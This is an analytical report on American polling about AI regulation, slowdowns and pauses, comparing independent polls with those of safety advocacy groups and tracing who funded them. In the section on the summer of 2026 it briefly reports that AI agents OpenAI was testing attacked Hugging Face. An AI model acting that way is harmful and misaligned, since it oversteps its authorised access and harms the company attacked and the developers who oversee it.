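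Second Raven concludes that what people had in mind determined their answers. The survey can't show this, because nobody assigned people to think about society. The interviewer asked what they had in mind only after they had answered, so someone who already dislikes AI may bring up job losses to explain their answer. The second group also had only about 180 people. The replication wasn't very close either, since Ipsos had found Americans almost evenly split, at 42% to 41%. Still, a question about "products and services" could plausibly lead people to think of their own phones, while a question about regulating AI leads them to think of everyone else.

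Two surveys asked whether AI will do more good than harm and got different results. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% expected more good than harm, 41% more harm than good, and 46% equal amounts. Elsey and Moss asked a similar question with more answer choices, and 48% expected more good and 31% more harm. Elsey and Moss suggest that Monmouth's description may have made people imagine something hostile. The extra choices probably mattered too, because people who lean slightly one way will often choose "equal" if the alternatives sound too strong.

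Changing only the name of the technology seems to matter less. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* reports an experiment that asked some people whether "AI" should be carefully managed, others about "robots" and others about both. The answers did not differ between the groups. Dreksler, Law and colleagues nevertheless warn in their review, *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (2025), that results on AI depend heavily on how pollsters frame the question, whom they ask and when.

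### Hearing both sides at length

Most poll questions give each side a sentence or two at most. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave respondents much more in a survey of 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025.

The survey described in the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took about 20 minutes. People read a briefing on AI's benefits and risks, then arguments for and against each proposal, and rated how convincing they found each argument before giving a final view. According to the report, experts from each side of the debate reviewed the material.

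The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains the full wording and results. The middle columns of the table below show the lowest and highest shares of people who found an argument convincing.

| Proposal | Arguments for | Arguments against | Favour / oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests before AI makes important decisions, such as on loans or hiring | 77–84 | 59–69 | 79 / 20 |
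| Government audits of such systems already in use | No separate arguments | No separate arguments | 78 / 23 |
| Companies tell the government about training data on request | 78–80 | 59–66 | 74 / 26 |
| Labels on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) | 83–84 | 53–57 | 80 / 20 |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign adverts | 82 | 53–56 | 80 / 20 |
| Treaty against weapons that choose to fire without a human | 74–81 | 60–64 | 74 / 26 |

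Majorities found every argument on both sides convincing. For example, 84% were convinced that companies cut corners on safety testing, and 64% were convinced by the reply that the industry was already developing its own tests and standards, so at least 48% found both convincing. Some of them were probably weighing two reasonable points, and others may have been agreeing with whatever they read. The two sides differ more clearly in the share of people who found their arguments "very convincing". On testing before use, that share was 33% to 47% for each supporting argument and 19% to 25% for each opposing one.

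The opponents' most successful argument on testing was that federal bureaucrats could insert political bias into the tests. Although 69% found this convincing, 79% still favoured the tests.

The arguments weren't perfectly matched. The case for testing included a true story about a state system that wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud, and some of them lost their homes. The case against it made general points about innovation and costs, without a comparable story, such as one about a patient who died because a useful product came late. The survey also had no "not sure" option and no comparison group that skipped the arguments, so its results can't show how far the arguments moved anyone.

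The survey does show that large majorities can still support a proposal after being given a long case against it. Its results were also similar to those of Maryland's survey in March 2024. Support for testing fell from 81% to 79%, and support for the weapons treaty fell the most, from 81% to 74%. But these proposals mostly concern AI that people can already use. Maryland didn't ask about a pause or a ban on superintelligence, which would be a harder test of the safety groups' claims.

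### What reading about extinction does

Critics of safety groups worry that talk of extinction distorts people's views of everything else about AI. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested one version of this worry in three experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 3,000 people split equally between the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

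In one experiment, some people saw five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw five about present harms such as bias, or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. Comparing separate groups avoids the main weakness of the Existential Risk Observatory's tests, in which the same people rated their concern before and after watching a video.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 6% to 7% of the scale's range. On a 10-point scale in the third experiment, it rose by 0.31, which could be chance after correcting for the number of tests.

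The headlines had no consistent effect on worries about present harms. In the second experiment, people who saw them expected present harms to have a smaller impact, by 0.42 points out of 10. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment, where every group that Hoes and Gilardi compared thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

These results make it less likely that early questions about extinction would greatly change answers to later questions about bias or jobs. They are weaker evidence about support for policies, because people have had years to form a view of technology and jobs but may first hear of a licensing scheme for AI developers when a pollster asks whether they support it.

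### Why unfamiliar proposals are easier to move

Survey researchers have known for decades that people will give opinions on things they know nothing about. In one experiment, George Bishop and colleagues (1980) asked people in the Cincinnati area about a "Public Affairs Act" that didn't exist. About a third gave an opinion when the question didn't offer an easy way to say they had none. Elsey and Moss warn that their own questions about AI may be measuring similar "pseudo-opinions", as researchers call them.

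*The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), by the political scientist John Zaller, argues that people usually hold a mixture of conflicting considerations and answer from whichever ones come to mind, which means that many of these answers are not random guesses. Someone who has followed the abortion debate for twenty years has plenty to draw on, so one more sentence from a pollster changes little. But a person hearing about compulsory audits of AI models for the first time may have only the pollster's sentence and a general feeling about technology companies.

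Acquiescence bias can also have a larger effect for the same reason. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser (1981) found that about 60% of people agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, while about 57% of another group agreed with the reverse statement. A person with no firm view can easily find either statement reasonable.

Academic questionnaires on AI can also use one-sided wording. In the survey for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents said how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation". An earlier question, on whether AI is an opportunity or a risk, is better because it names both ends of the scale.

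The theory seems to predict that wording should have strongly affected answers to the pause question, since the proposal was only weeks old. It didn't, perhaps because "pause" is easy to understand and people could answer from a general preference for caution. Another possible explanation is that the critics in YouGov's question spoke vaguely of "enormous social and economic benefits". When Pew mentioned thousands of casualties in its question about Iraq, support fell by 25 points. A comparable test for AI would tell a random half of the sample about a specific harm from the pause, such as a delay to a cancer treatment.

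### Which results to trust

Such tests are still rare for proposals to pause or ban AI. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) says it used split-sample experiments in its June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, but it doesn't identify which questions it split. Across eight questions, it reports support for federal oversight ranging from 59% for national-security testing to 78% for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. This range is a weak test of wording because the questions describe different policies. AIPI concedes on its website that the size of the majority "depends on the question".

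The AI Policy Institute found even higher figures, from 82% to 86%, on three agree/disagree statements, including one that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". These statements mentioned no drawbacks, and some people probably agreed out of habit.

The alternative offered affected answers much more than any difference in phrasing. As in AIPI's January surveys, far more people chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI when the alternative was no regulation (63%) than when it was mandatory standards (21%). When the alternative was data centres without AI rules, 57% wanted to ban local data centres, compared with 38% when the alternative was data centres with safeguards.

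The safest conclusion from AI polls is therefore that more people support than oppose safety tests, audits and similar rules, whether or not the poll presents opposing arguments. A 50-point lead on such a question would probably survive any fair rewording, but a 10-point lead might not.

Exact percentages are less reliable, especially for proposals that few people have heard of. Support for a pause ranged from 51% to 69% within two weeks in 2023, even though none of the questions was outrageous. The results most sensitive to wording are overall judgments of whether AI is good or bad, the number of people "concerned" about extinction, and support for a ban.

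## What do pollsters without an AI campaign find?

Pollsters who don't campaign on AI also find that most Americans want more regulation of it and think it is developing too fast. Their majorities for regulation are nearly as large as those in the safety groups' polls. Support for a pause is weaker, and in a September 2026 poll it was just under half.

### Who wrote the question?

Independent polls can be hard to recognise because the same firms run both independent and commissioned polls. YouGov publishes its own surveys and also puts clients' questions to its panel for a fee. It wrote its April 2023 question about a six-month pause itself. But AIPI commissioned the survey in which 63% wanted to prevent superintelligence, and a co-sponsor of SB 1047 commissioned the one in which 78% supported the bill. A journalist could accurately call any of these "a YouGov poll", and readers wouldn't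 know whether the person who worded the questions was campaigning for a bill.

YouGov also polls for news organisations. CBS News (2026) published results from 2,064 adults the firm interviewed on 13–15 May 2026. Six weeks earlier, YouGov had asked a similar question about jobs in its own survey, so comparing the two polls gives some idea of how a client's choices can affect the results. In YouGov's survey, 64% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in the country, 7% thought it would increase the number, 11% expected no effect and 18% weren't sure. CBS apparently offered no "not sure" option, and 65% of its respondents expected fewer jobs, 18% expected more and 17% expected no effect. Leaving out that option barely changed the share who expected fewer jobs, but more than doubled the share who expected more.

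Ipsos has a similar mix of clients. It polls for Reuters, ABC News and The Washington Post, and in autumn 2025 Ipsos (2026) surveyed roughly 21,000 adults in 21 countries for Google. Google sells AI, so that survey is an industry poll, however good the fieldwork was. The polling firm's name helps readers judge the quality of the sample, but they need the sponsor's name to see who might have wanted a particular answer.

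YouGov does not fully disclose its own surveys either. Its published toplines from an August 2025 survey contain eleven numbered questions and a note that the firm left out 66 others. Most of those were probably about unrelated subjects, but nobody outside the firm can check whether any came before the AI questions and affected the answers. AIPI is more open than YouGov in this respect, because its press releases link to full toplines.

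### The results side by side

The best samples come from panels recruited at random. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults conducted on 24–28 September 2026 by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. *Artificial Intelligence* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) covers two surveys of about 1,300 adults each, the first in February and March 2026 and the second in June and July. More than nine in ten of the second group had also taken part in the first survey.

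*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes the December 2025 poll by Fox News, which draws its respondents at random from a national voter file. Politico's polling firm, Public First, interviewed 2,064 adults online on 13–15 September 2026, according to *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (Laidlaw, 2026), an article for the conservative outlet The Blaze. CBS polled on 16–18 September, and its headline result was that "Americans want to slow development but not stop it", as stated in the full title of *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026). The oldest independent figures in the table come from YouGov's pause experiment and a yearly survey that Gallup (2026) runs with Bentley University.

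| Subject | Independent poll (%) | Advocacy poll (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect | Gallup, 2023: more harm than good 40 | AIPI, September 2023: risks outweigh benefits 71, too much caution would reduce benefits 29 |
| Regulation | YouGov, March–April 2026: more 75, no change 9, less 4 | AI Policy Institute, January 2026, ten districts: mandatory standards 81, no regulation 8 |
| State AI laws | YouGov, March–April 2026: against blocking them 40, for blocking them 31 | AIPI, January 2026, ten districts: let states set rules 49, federal rules only 37 |
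| Slower or more careful development | Fox News, December 2025: careful 80, rapid 20 | Bryson Gillette for FLI, September–October 2025: slow and heavily regulated, nearly 75 |
| A pause, 2023 | YouGov, 7–11 April: support 57 to 61, oppose 19 to 22 | AIPI, July: support 49, oppose 25 |
| A pause, 2025–26 | Politico and Public First, September 2026: pause 48, continue 31 | Bryson Gillette for FLI, September–October 2025: pause until proven safe, just under 67 |
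| A complete stop | CBS News, September 2026: very few want AI stopped completely | Bryson Gillette for FLI, September–October 2025: nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, 30 |

In every row but the last, the two kinds of pollster found the same side ahead, though the advocates didn't always find the larger majority. In 2023 YouGov found more support for a pause than AIPI did, probably because YouGov asked about a six-month pause on "some kinds" of AI development, while AIPI asked about a legally enforced pause on advanced research.

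The last row is not a fair comparison because CBS asked about AI, which includes the chatbots and medical tools people already use, while FLI asked only about superhuman AI. Someone could easily want to keep the existing tools and never build superhuman AI. None of the independent polls in the table asked about a ban on superintelligence, so they can't confirm or refute the safety groups' boldest results.

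### Is AI good or bad?

The widest gap in the table is on AI's overall effect, where AIPI found 71% and Gallup found 40%. This is partly because Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and AIPI didn't. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 52% chose that answer and 39% said AI does more harm than good. Annenberg also offered a middle option. In its summer sample, 39% expected AI's impact on the country to be negative, 18% positive and 35% equal.

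An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026 offered no middle option. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. That majority is 14 points below AIPI's figure. AIPI's answer also covered people who only wanted caution, which probably accounts for much of the difference, though the polls were three years apart.

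Most Americans call AI bad for society when they have to choose, but it would be wrong to say that most think it does more harm than good. No safety group was involved in producing either figure.

People are also more pessimistic about AI's effects on society than on their own lives. In YouGov's spring survey, 46% expected the effects on society to be negative and 31% positive, while 28% expected the effects on their own lives to be negative and 31% positive. ABC's respondents split 50% to 49% on whether AI was good or bad for them personally. Similarly, in Second Raven's small survey, people who thought about individuals were much more positive than people who thought about society.

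### Regulation

YouGov's plain question about how much to regulate AI is the best available check on AIPI's much-criticised 81% to 8% result. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 48% of respondents wanted much more regulation, 27% wanted somewhat more, 9% wanted no change, 4% wanted less and 11% weren't sure.

If people who wanted no change count as opponents of new rules, supporters led by 62 points in YouGov's poll, compared with 73 in AIPI's. AIPI's slanted options may therefore have added about ten points to its lead. This estimate is rough because AIPI interviewed likely voters in ten competitive districts, while YouGov interviewed adult citizens across the country. It is also unclear from YouGov's answers what sort of regulation people had in mind. Some of the 75% may want labels on fake videos and have no view on testing the largest models.

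Other pollsters also found majorities in favor of regulating AI, though their size varied. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 74% thought the government wasn't doing enough. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of voters in a May Fox News poll called regulation extremely or very urgent. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* has the lowest figure, with 59% in favor of stricter government oversight.

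Annenberg recruits its panel at random, and most of the Fox News respondents spoke to a live interviewer, so these majorities can't be the result of bots and people clicking for money in opt-in panels. Annenberg also found majorities in both parties, with 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans saying the government had done too little.

FLI claims that people who know more about AI want stronger regulation. In Annenberg's poll, however, the people who used AI most were the least likely to say the government had done too little: 63% of those who used it many times or almost every day in the past month said so, compared with 70% of light users and 71% of people who hadn't used it at all. But using AI isn't the same as understanding it, and with samples this small the differences could be chance.

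Many people in the independent polls seem to want AI rules but lack much confidence in the people who would write them. A question that offers only guardrails or no regulation would miss these doubts. In the May Fox News poll, slightly more voters gave a great deal of responsibility for addressing AI regulation to the tech industry (54%) than to the federal government (51%). Another Fox News poll, reported in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, found that 63% lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. When AP-NORC asked which party would do a better job on AI, the most common answer was neither, at 39%.

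Opposing campaigns could each cite independent polls on state AI laws. In its first survey, Annenberg found that 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, while 15% wanted the states to and 33% weren't sure. A company that wants Congress to override state laws could cite this. Its opponents could cite YouGov, which found a 9-point lead for those against blocking state laws. The results are compatible, since a person can want the federal government to lead without wanting it to stop states from acting in the meantime. When AIPI polled voters in the ten districts, it found a 12-point lead for letting states set their own rules, so the campaigners and the independent pollster nearly agree on this issue.

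### Too fast?

AP-NORC found in September that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Its summary says "a quarter" thought the pace was about right, while the Associated Press story, printed in the Los Angeles Times as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, gives 27%. The exact figure is probably 27%, because it brings the total to 99%.

Independent pollsters disagree a good deal about the size of this majority. YouGov (2026) reports that 71% of Americans said "too fast" in a poll on 9–11 May. Public First's April poll for Politico found only 44%, according to *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026), Viral Trends Report's repost of Politico's article. About 60% said so in the undated Fox News poll on jobs. Blue Rose Research, which works for Democrats, found 57% in March, with 15% unsure.

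YouGov and Public First polled about a month apart, with no campaigner involved, and their results differed by 27 points. That is larger than most of the gaps between independent polls and advocacy polls. Different samples and answer options may explain it. Whatever the reason, a safety group's figure can be 10 or 15 points above one independent poll's without anyone having cheated.

The share who said that AI was moving too slowly hardly varies. It was 1% in a second YouGov poll at the end of May, 2% in YouGov's earlier poll and in Blue Rose's, 6% in Fox News's and 8% in AP-NORC's. Most people who disagree that AI is moving too fast think that the pace is fine.

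In AIPI's poll, 83% said AI progress should go slower, but the question had no middle option. When AP-NORC offered "about right", roughly a quarter of people chose it.

### From regulation to a pause

Support is lower for more drastic proposals. The figures below are from independent polls, and all but the first are from September 2026.

| What people said | In favour | Against | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
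| AI should be more regulated / less regulated (YouGov, spring) | 75 | 4 | +71 |
| AI is developing too fast / too slowly (AP-NORC) | 64 | 8 | +56 |
| A slowdown would be good / bad (Reuters/Ipsos) | 55 | 13 | +42 |
| Pause development / continue (Politico and Public First) | 48 | 31 | +17 |

The share in favour drops by 27 points from the top row to the bottom, while the difference drops by 54. A headline that gives only the percentage in favour leaves out half of the change. Many of the people who leave the majority turn against the proposal rather than becoming undecided.

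The rows come from different pollsters who offered different answer options, so the exact differences between rows mean little. "Too fast" is also a complaint rather than a policy. But the pattern fits people paying attention to the questions much better than it fits people agreeing with anything that sounded cautious.

The safety groups' own polls show a similar pattern. In FLI's survey, heavy regulation had more support than a pause, which had more support than a permanent ban. AIPI found in June 2026 that more people preferred mandatory standards over no regulation than preferred a temporary ban over no regulation.

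FLI's figure for a pause is still well above Politico's 48%. Politico asked respondents to choose between pausing and continuing, and 22% didn't know. Among those who took a side, 61% favoured a pause. FLI let people rate each policy on its own, so they could support a pause without rejecting an alternative. It also asked about a pause "until safety is proven", which makes the idea easier to accept, although the pause could last forever. Its respondents had also just read a description of superhuman AI, which Politico's presumably hadn't.

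Results also depend on who is polled. Laidlaw's article divides Politico's respondents by their 2024 vote: 16% of Trump voters and 13% of Harris voters didn't know whether to pause. Both figures are below the overall 22%, so people who voted for neither must have been unsure much more often. AIPI usually interviews likely voters, who can be expected to have firmer opinions than the general public. This alone could make its majorities a few points larger.

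In Politico's poll, a pause also looks more partisan than regulation. Harris voters favoured a pause by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters were almost evenly divided, at 44% to 40%. Safety groups often say their cause unites left and right, which is a fair description of support for regulation but less so for a pause.

### Does support survive a cost?

Several independent polls mention a drawback of caution in their questions, and at first sight this makes no difference to the answers. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, 80% chose a careful approach to manage the risks, and 20% preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. In May 2026, 80% of voters told Fox News that regulation should put protecting the public interest first, and 19% chose promoting innovation. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, described in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*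 (2025), 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% preferred to move fast and accept errors.

These questions have the same faults as AIPI's. Each sets a sensible-sounding option against a reckless or selfish one, and the answers add up to about 100%, which means few people can have said they were unsure. Someone who thinks innovation is in the public interest can't say so. ITIF could fairly make the same complaints about Fox News that it made about Blue Rose.

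Critics who reject AIPI's results because of such questions should therefore reject these too. But the safety groups can't use them as independent confirmation, because two polls with the same slant will tend to agree even if both are wrong. Plainer questions, such as YouGov's on regulation and AP-NORC's on pace, are better evidence. Small design precautions also help. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, Pew Research Center (2026) varied the order of the first two answers to a question about the growing use of AI in daily life, so that neither always had the advantage of coming first.

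AP-NORC handled trade-offs better than Fox News did. It asked people to rate several government priorities separately, so they could have called all of them important. About 80% said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Around half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Fewer people seem to strongly value what a slowdown might hinder than what it might protect. That makes the Fox News results more believable, although rating priorities is easier than giving one up.

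Independent pollsters can also ask confusing questions about China. Annenberg asked what impact AI would have on "U.S. competition with China", and 5% said positive, 43% said negative and 30% weren't sure. A person who thinks China will win and a person who thinks the rivalry will become more dangerous would both say negative, but they might want opposite policies.

A pause would probably need some agreement with other countries, since an American one could let another country take the lead. In the May Fox News poll, 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently. Support for a pause might be lower than in Politico's poll if the question specified an international pause and named the countries that would have to sign.

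The least demanding policies have broad support and little opposition. In the Rutgers survey, 76% said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants, and 77% said schools should disclose when it evaluates students. Fewer than 6% disagreed with either.

### What people fear

Independent polls vary most on extinction, as they did in 2023. In August 2025, YouGov asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 16% included AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war, 34% for climate change and 26% for a pandemic. In an ABC poll in October 2026, 33% said AI's growth carried a high risk of human extinction.

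Public First had asked a similar question in September. Laidlaw reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. His article says that "more than half" believe AI could wipe out humanity, which is true only if the people who saw a moderate risk are counted. AIPI likewise counted "somewhat likely" answers in its first press release. This seems to be common among people who write about polls, whether or not they campaign on AI.

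A third of the public is still a lot of people to see a high risk of human extinction from one technology. But extinction came last among the dangers in ABC's results, where 73% worried about a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% about lost jobs, and 62% about people becoming unable to make decisions without AI.

Pew's surveys found similar results. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed surveys of more than 5,000 adults and 1,000 AI experts. When asked to describe AI's main risks in their own words, people most often mentioned an erosion of human abilities, such as children never learning to think for themselves. 56% of the public was highly concerned about job losses, compared with 25% of the experts.

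Because no pollster suggested these open answers, they make it unlikely that the safety groups' questions created the public's unease. They also suggest that the public's main worries differ from the ones that led these groups to start campaigning. Some people did mention *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Yam thinks such films prepared people to fear AI, whereas nothing similar prepared them to fear smartphones. Both films came out decades before the donors whom David Sacks blamed began to fund work on AI risk.

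Pew has a little evidence against one possible reply from AI companies, that people always distrust new technology. In 1999, when about 40% of Americans used the internet, 62% said they liked having access to so much information. Yam warned that the comparison with AI is loose, because people chose to go online but often can't tell whether they are dealing with AI.

### Before and after the summer of 2026

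Most advocacy polls date from before the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face. The independent polls on a slowdown and a pause came later, in September, when current and former Anthropic employees were publicly warning that AI could kill everyone and the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slower pace. Politico's pollster was surveying people that same week. If the news raised support for a pause to 48%, support would have been lower in an ordinary month, and the gap with FLI's 2025 figure would have been wider.

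The 2023 and 2026 polls can't be checked against each other because YouGov and Politico worded their questions differently and used different samples. Support for a pause seems to have fallen from about 60% in YouGov's experiment to 48% in Politico's poll, even though AI had become far more capable and had attacked a real company, but support could actually have risen.

Annenberg's two surveys are better evidence about change, because mostly the same people answered the same questions in both. Between early spring and early summer, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, which could easily be chance. The share who expected AI's impact on the country to be negative fell from 42% to 39%, which could also be chance. Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%, so the surveys could detect a real change.

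Individuals' answers on AI's impact were also fairly consistent between the two surveys, with a correlation of 0.64 (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). If people had been inventing opinions on the spot, the correlation would have been much lower. This suggests people have real opinions about AI in general, but not necessarily about proposals such as licences for developers, which Annenberg didn't ask about.

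The second survey ended on 19 July, before the public learned that OpenAI's own agents were behind the Hugging Face attack, so it can't show how the attack affected opinion. Comparing different pollsters doesn't help much either. YouGov found 71% for "too fast" in May and AP-NORC found 64% in September, but the gap may only reflect the difference between their panels.

Whether concern about AI appears to be rising depends on the poll and the starting year. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who think the government isn't doing enough about AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. In Gallup's, the share who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. From Gallup's figures, a safety group could truthfully report that Americans have turned against AI since 2025, and an AI company that opinion has barely changed since 2023.

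## Who paid for the polls, and does the money show in the results?

AIPI's largest publicly documented donor is Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype and has worried for years that AI could wipe out humanity. He gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which publicly lists grants to AIPI of $142,000 and $300,000 in 2024 and $1,635,000 in 2025. The list describes all three as general support and doesn't link them to any particular poll.

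The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) depends heavily on this money. It says on its fundraising page that its charitable arm spent $1.12 million in 2025, so Tallinn's grant from that year would have covered almost a year and a half of work at that rate. AIPI also says there that the fund had given it about $2.3 million over the previous twelve months, but the two amounts it names add up to only $1.635 million, which matches the fund's own list. Even with both 2024 grants added, the total would be less than $2.1 million, so the $2.3 million figure is probably a mistake.

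Tallinn doesn't choose every grant alone. In the fund's main process, a panel of evaluators estimates how much good each extra dollar would do at each organisation. Tallinn decides how far to defer to each evaluator and can adjust the final amounts. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), AIPI's $142,000 came entirely from the three evaluators on a track concerned with freedom, and the other nine recommended nothing. The main panel was much more supportive a year later, accounting for $958,000 of AIPI's 2025 grant, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

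The $300,000 came through a different route, a small committee that includes Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says the committee approaches organisations itself and does not take applications. The committee sometimes funds its own project ideas, but AIPI's grant was for general support.

The list has no grant to AIPI from 2023, when AIPI published the poll in which 63% of respondents wanted to prevent superintelligence. Either someone else paid for that poll or Tallinn's money reached AIPI some other way. Critics who say Tallinn's money produced the majorities in AIPI's early polls would need to show how it did so.

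### Measuring opinion and changing it

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) calls itself "an independent research organization" and says its polls help governments take account of the public's priorities. It is more explicit about its aims on its fundraising page, where it gives its mission as "to channel public concern into effective governance" and says success would be a large increase in awareness of AGI and superintelligence, both in Congress and among the public. AIPI promises to teach lawmakers about extreme risks, educate the public through the media, and run polls that show elected officials what voters want.

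AIPI is open about these aims, which fit the promise in its 2023 press release to both gauge and shape public opinion. But they create a conflict of interest, because AIPI measures the same public concern about AI that it tries to increase. A poll that finds high concern helps AIPI show donors that its media work is succeeding and gives lawmakers a reason to act, while a poll that finds low concern does neither. A company that measured its own customers' satisfaction would have much the same conflict, and most people would want to see its questionnaire before trusting the results.

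AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, also runs a separate lobbying non-profit, the AI Policy Network. AIPI is therefore "independent" only in the sense that AI companies don't control it.

Polling is a fairly small part of AIPI's work. Its 2026 base budget is $3.87 million, and about a quarter of that ($970,000) is for polling, research, events and meetings combined. AIPI doesn't say how much of this is for polls. Staff salaries, which take up over half the budget, presumably also pay for some of the polling work.

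### The other sponsors

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has a much larger fortune and less need to please its donors. Its *Finances* page credits Elon Musk with seed funding for its first research grants and Vitalik Buterin with a large unconditional gift in 2021, part of which serves as an endowment. FLI says it has received more than 1,800 donations and takes none from Big Tech. InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative watchdog group, values Buterin's gift at $665.8 million, while the cryptocurrency press puts it at $500 million. The gift was in cryptocurrency, so its value depends on the day it is priced. In 2023, FLI's income was only $624,714, of which $600,000 came from one person.

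Buterin has since criticised what FLI does with the money. Ergin's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Concerns Over FLI's Shift In Strategy* reports that he disagrees with its turn to political action and would prefer open-source defensive technology. He has also said that his donation doesn't mean he is involved in FLI's policy decisions, according to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation*. FLI's 2025 survey therefore shouldn't be treated as a statement of Buterin's views, though that doesn't make it neutral, because FLI has strong views of its own.

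The third sponsor is the CAIS Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. It is a 501(c)(4), a type of American non-profit that can lobby freely and doesn't have to name its donors. Its 2023 revenue was $718,870, all from grants and contributions, according to tax data collected by Cause IQ. Tallinn's $420,000 from that year would be 58% of the total if the Action Fund received it before the year ended. He gave another $2.6 million in 2024, the year of the Action Fund's poll on SB 1047.

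The Center for AI Safety, a separate charity, has a different main donor. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, also based on tax filings, lists $9.2 million from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. This money doesn't belong in the lobbying arm's income, since the figures don't show that it paid for the poll.

Tallinn's money also went to several other organisations that have run surveys or message tests on AI. The table shows the grants they have received since 2022 that appear on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list.

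| Organisation | Poll, survey or test | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| CAIS Action Fund | SB 1047 poll, May 2024 | $420,000 (2023), $2,621,000 (2024), $772,000 (2025) |
| AIPI | Polls since July 2023 | $442,000 (2024), $1,635,000 (2025) |
| AI Impacts | Survey of AI researchers | $546,000 (2022), $341,000 (2023), $351,000 (2026) |
| Institute for Family Studies | Poll on AI regulation | $295,000 (2026) |
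| Rethink Priorities | Pause poll, April 2023 | $150,000 (2022), $99,000 (2024), plus grants to individual teams |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Tests of news items | $44,000 (2022) |
| Seismic Foundation | Message test | $7,000 (2026) |

Nearly all of this money came from Tallinn. The exceptions are $162,000 of AI Impacts' 2023 total, which came from FLI, and $239,000 of its 2026 total, which came from Moskovitz. So the researchers who suspected that AI Impacts had funders worried about extinction were right, but this doesn't show that the funders influenced the questions.

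The table supports one good argument for critics. AIPI and the CAIS Action Fund, which both found large majorities for SB 1047, had the same major donor, so their results were less independent than they looked. The Institute for Family Studies is a less obvious case, since few readers of its AI poll would guess that a conservative think tank that writes mostly about marriage and children has any connection to Tallinn. However, its grant is also for general support and may have come after the poll.

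But the table also contains the best evidence against the idea that Tallinn's money determines results. Rethink Priorities added the opposing view to YouGov's question about a pause and reported much less support than YouGov did.

### How a sponsor can get the answer it wants

A sponsor can influence the impression its polls give without inventing data, most easily by choosing what to ask about. The AI Policy Institute tells donors that it concentrates on AGI and loss of control "as opposed to issues such as 'current harms'", and that its polling addresses these subjects directly. Even if every percentage in AIPI's polls is accurate, someone who read only those polls could wrongly conclude that Americans think mostly about superintelligence. Without suggested answers, Americans are more likely to mention lost skills or jobs.

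A sponsor can also choose the wording, as campaigners on both sides of SB 1047 did.

The last method is to run many polls and publish only the favourable ones. How much this helps the sponsor depends on how the polls differ. Suppose exactly half the public supports a law, and a sponsor asks ten separate samples of 1,000 people the same fair question. Each result will differ from the true figure by chance, with a standard error of about 1.6 points. The highest of the ten will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average, so publishing only that one would show support of about 52.4% instead of 50%.

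That gain is hardly worth the cost of nine extra polls, but a sponsor can gain much more by trying ten different wordings. In AIPI's survey of ten districts, the share who chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI was 40 points higher when the alternative was no regulation than when it was safety standards. AIPI published both results, but another sponsor could have hidden the lower one.

### What researchers have measured

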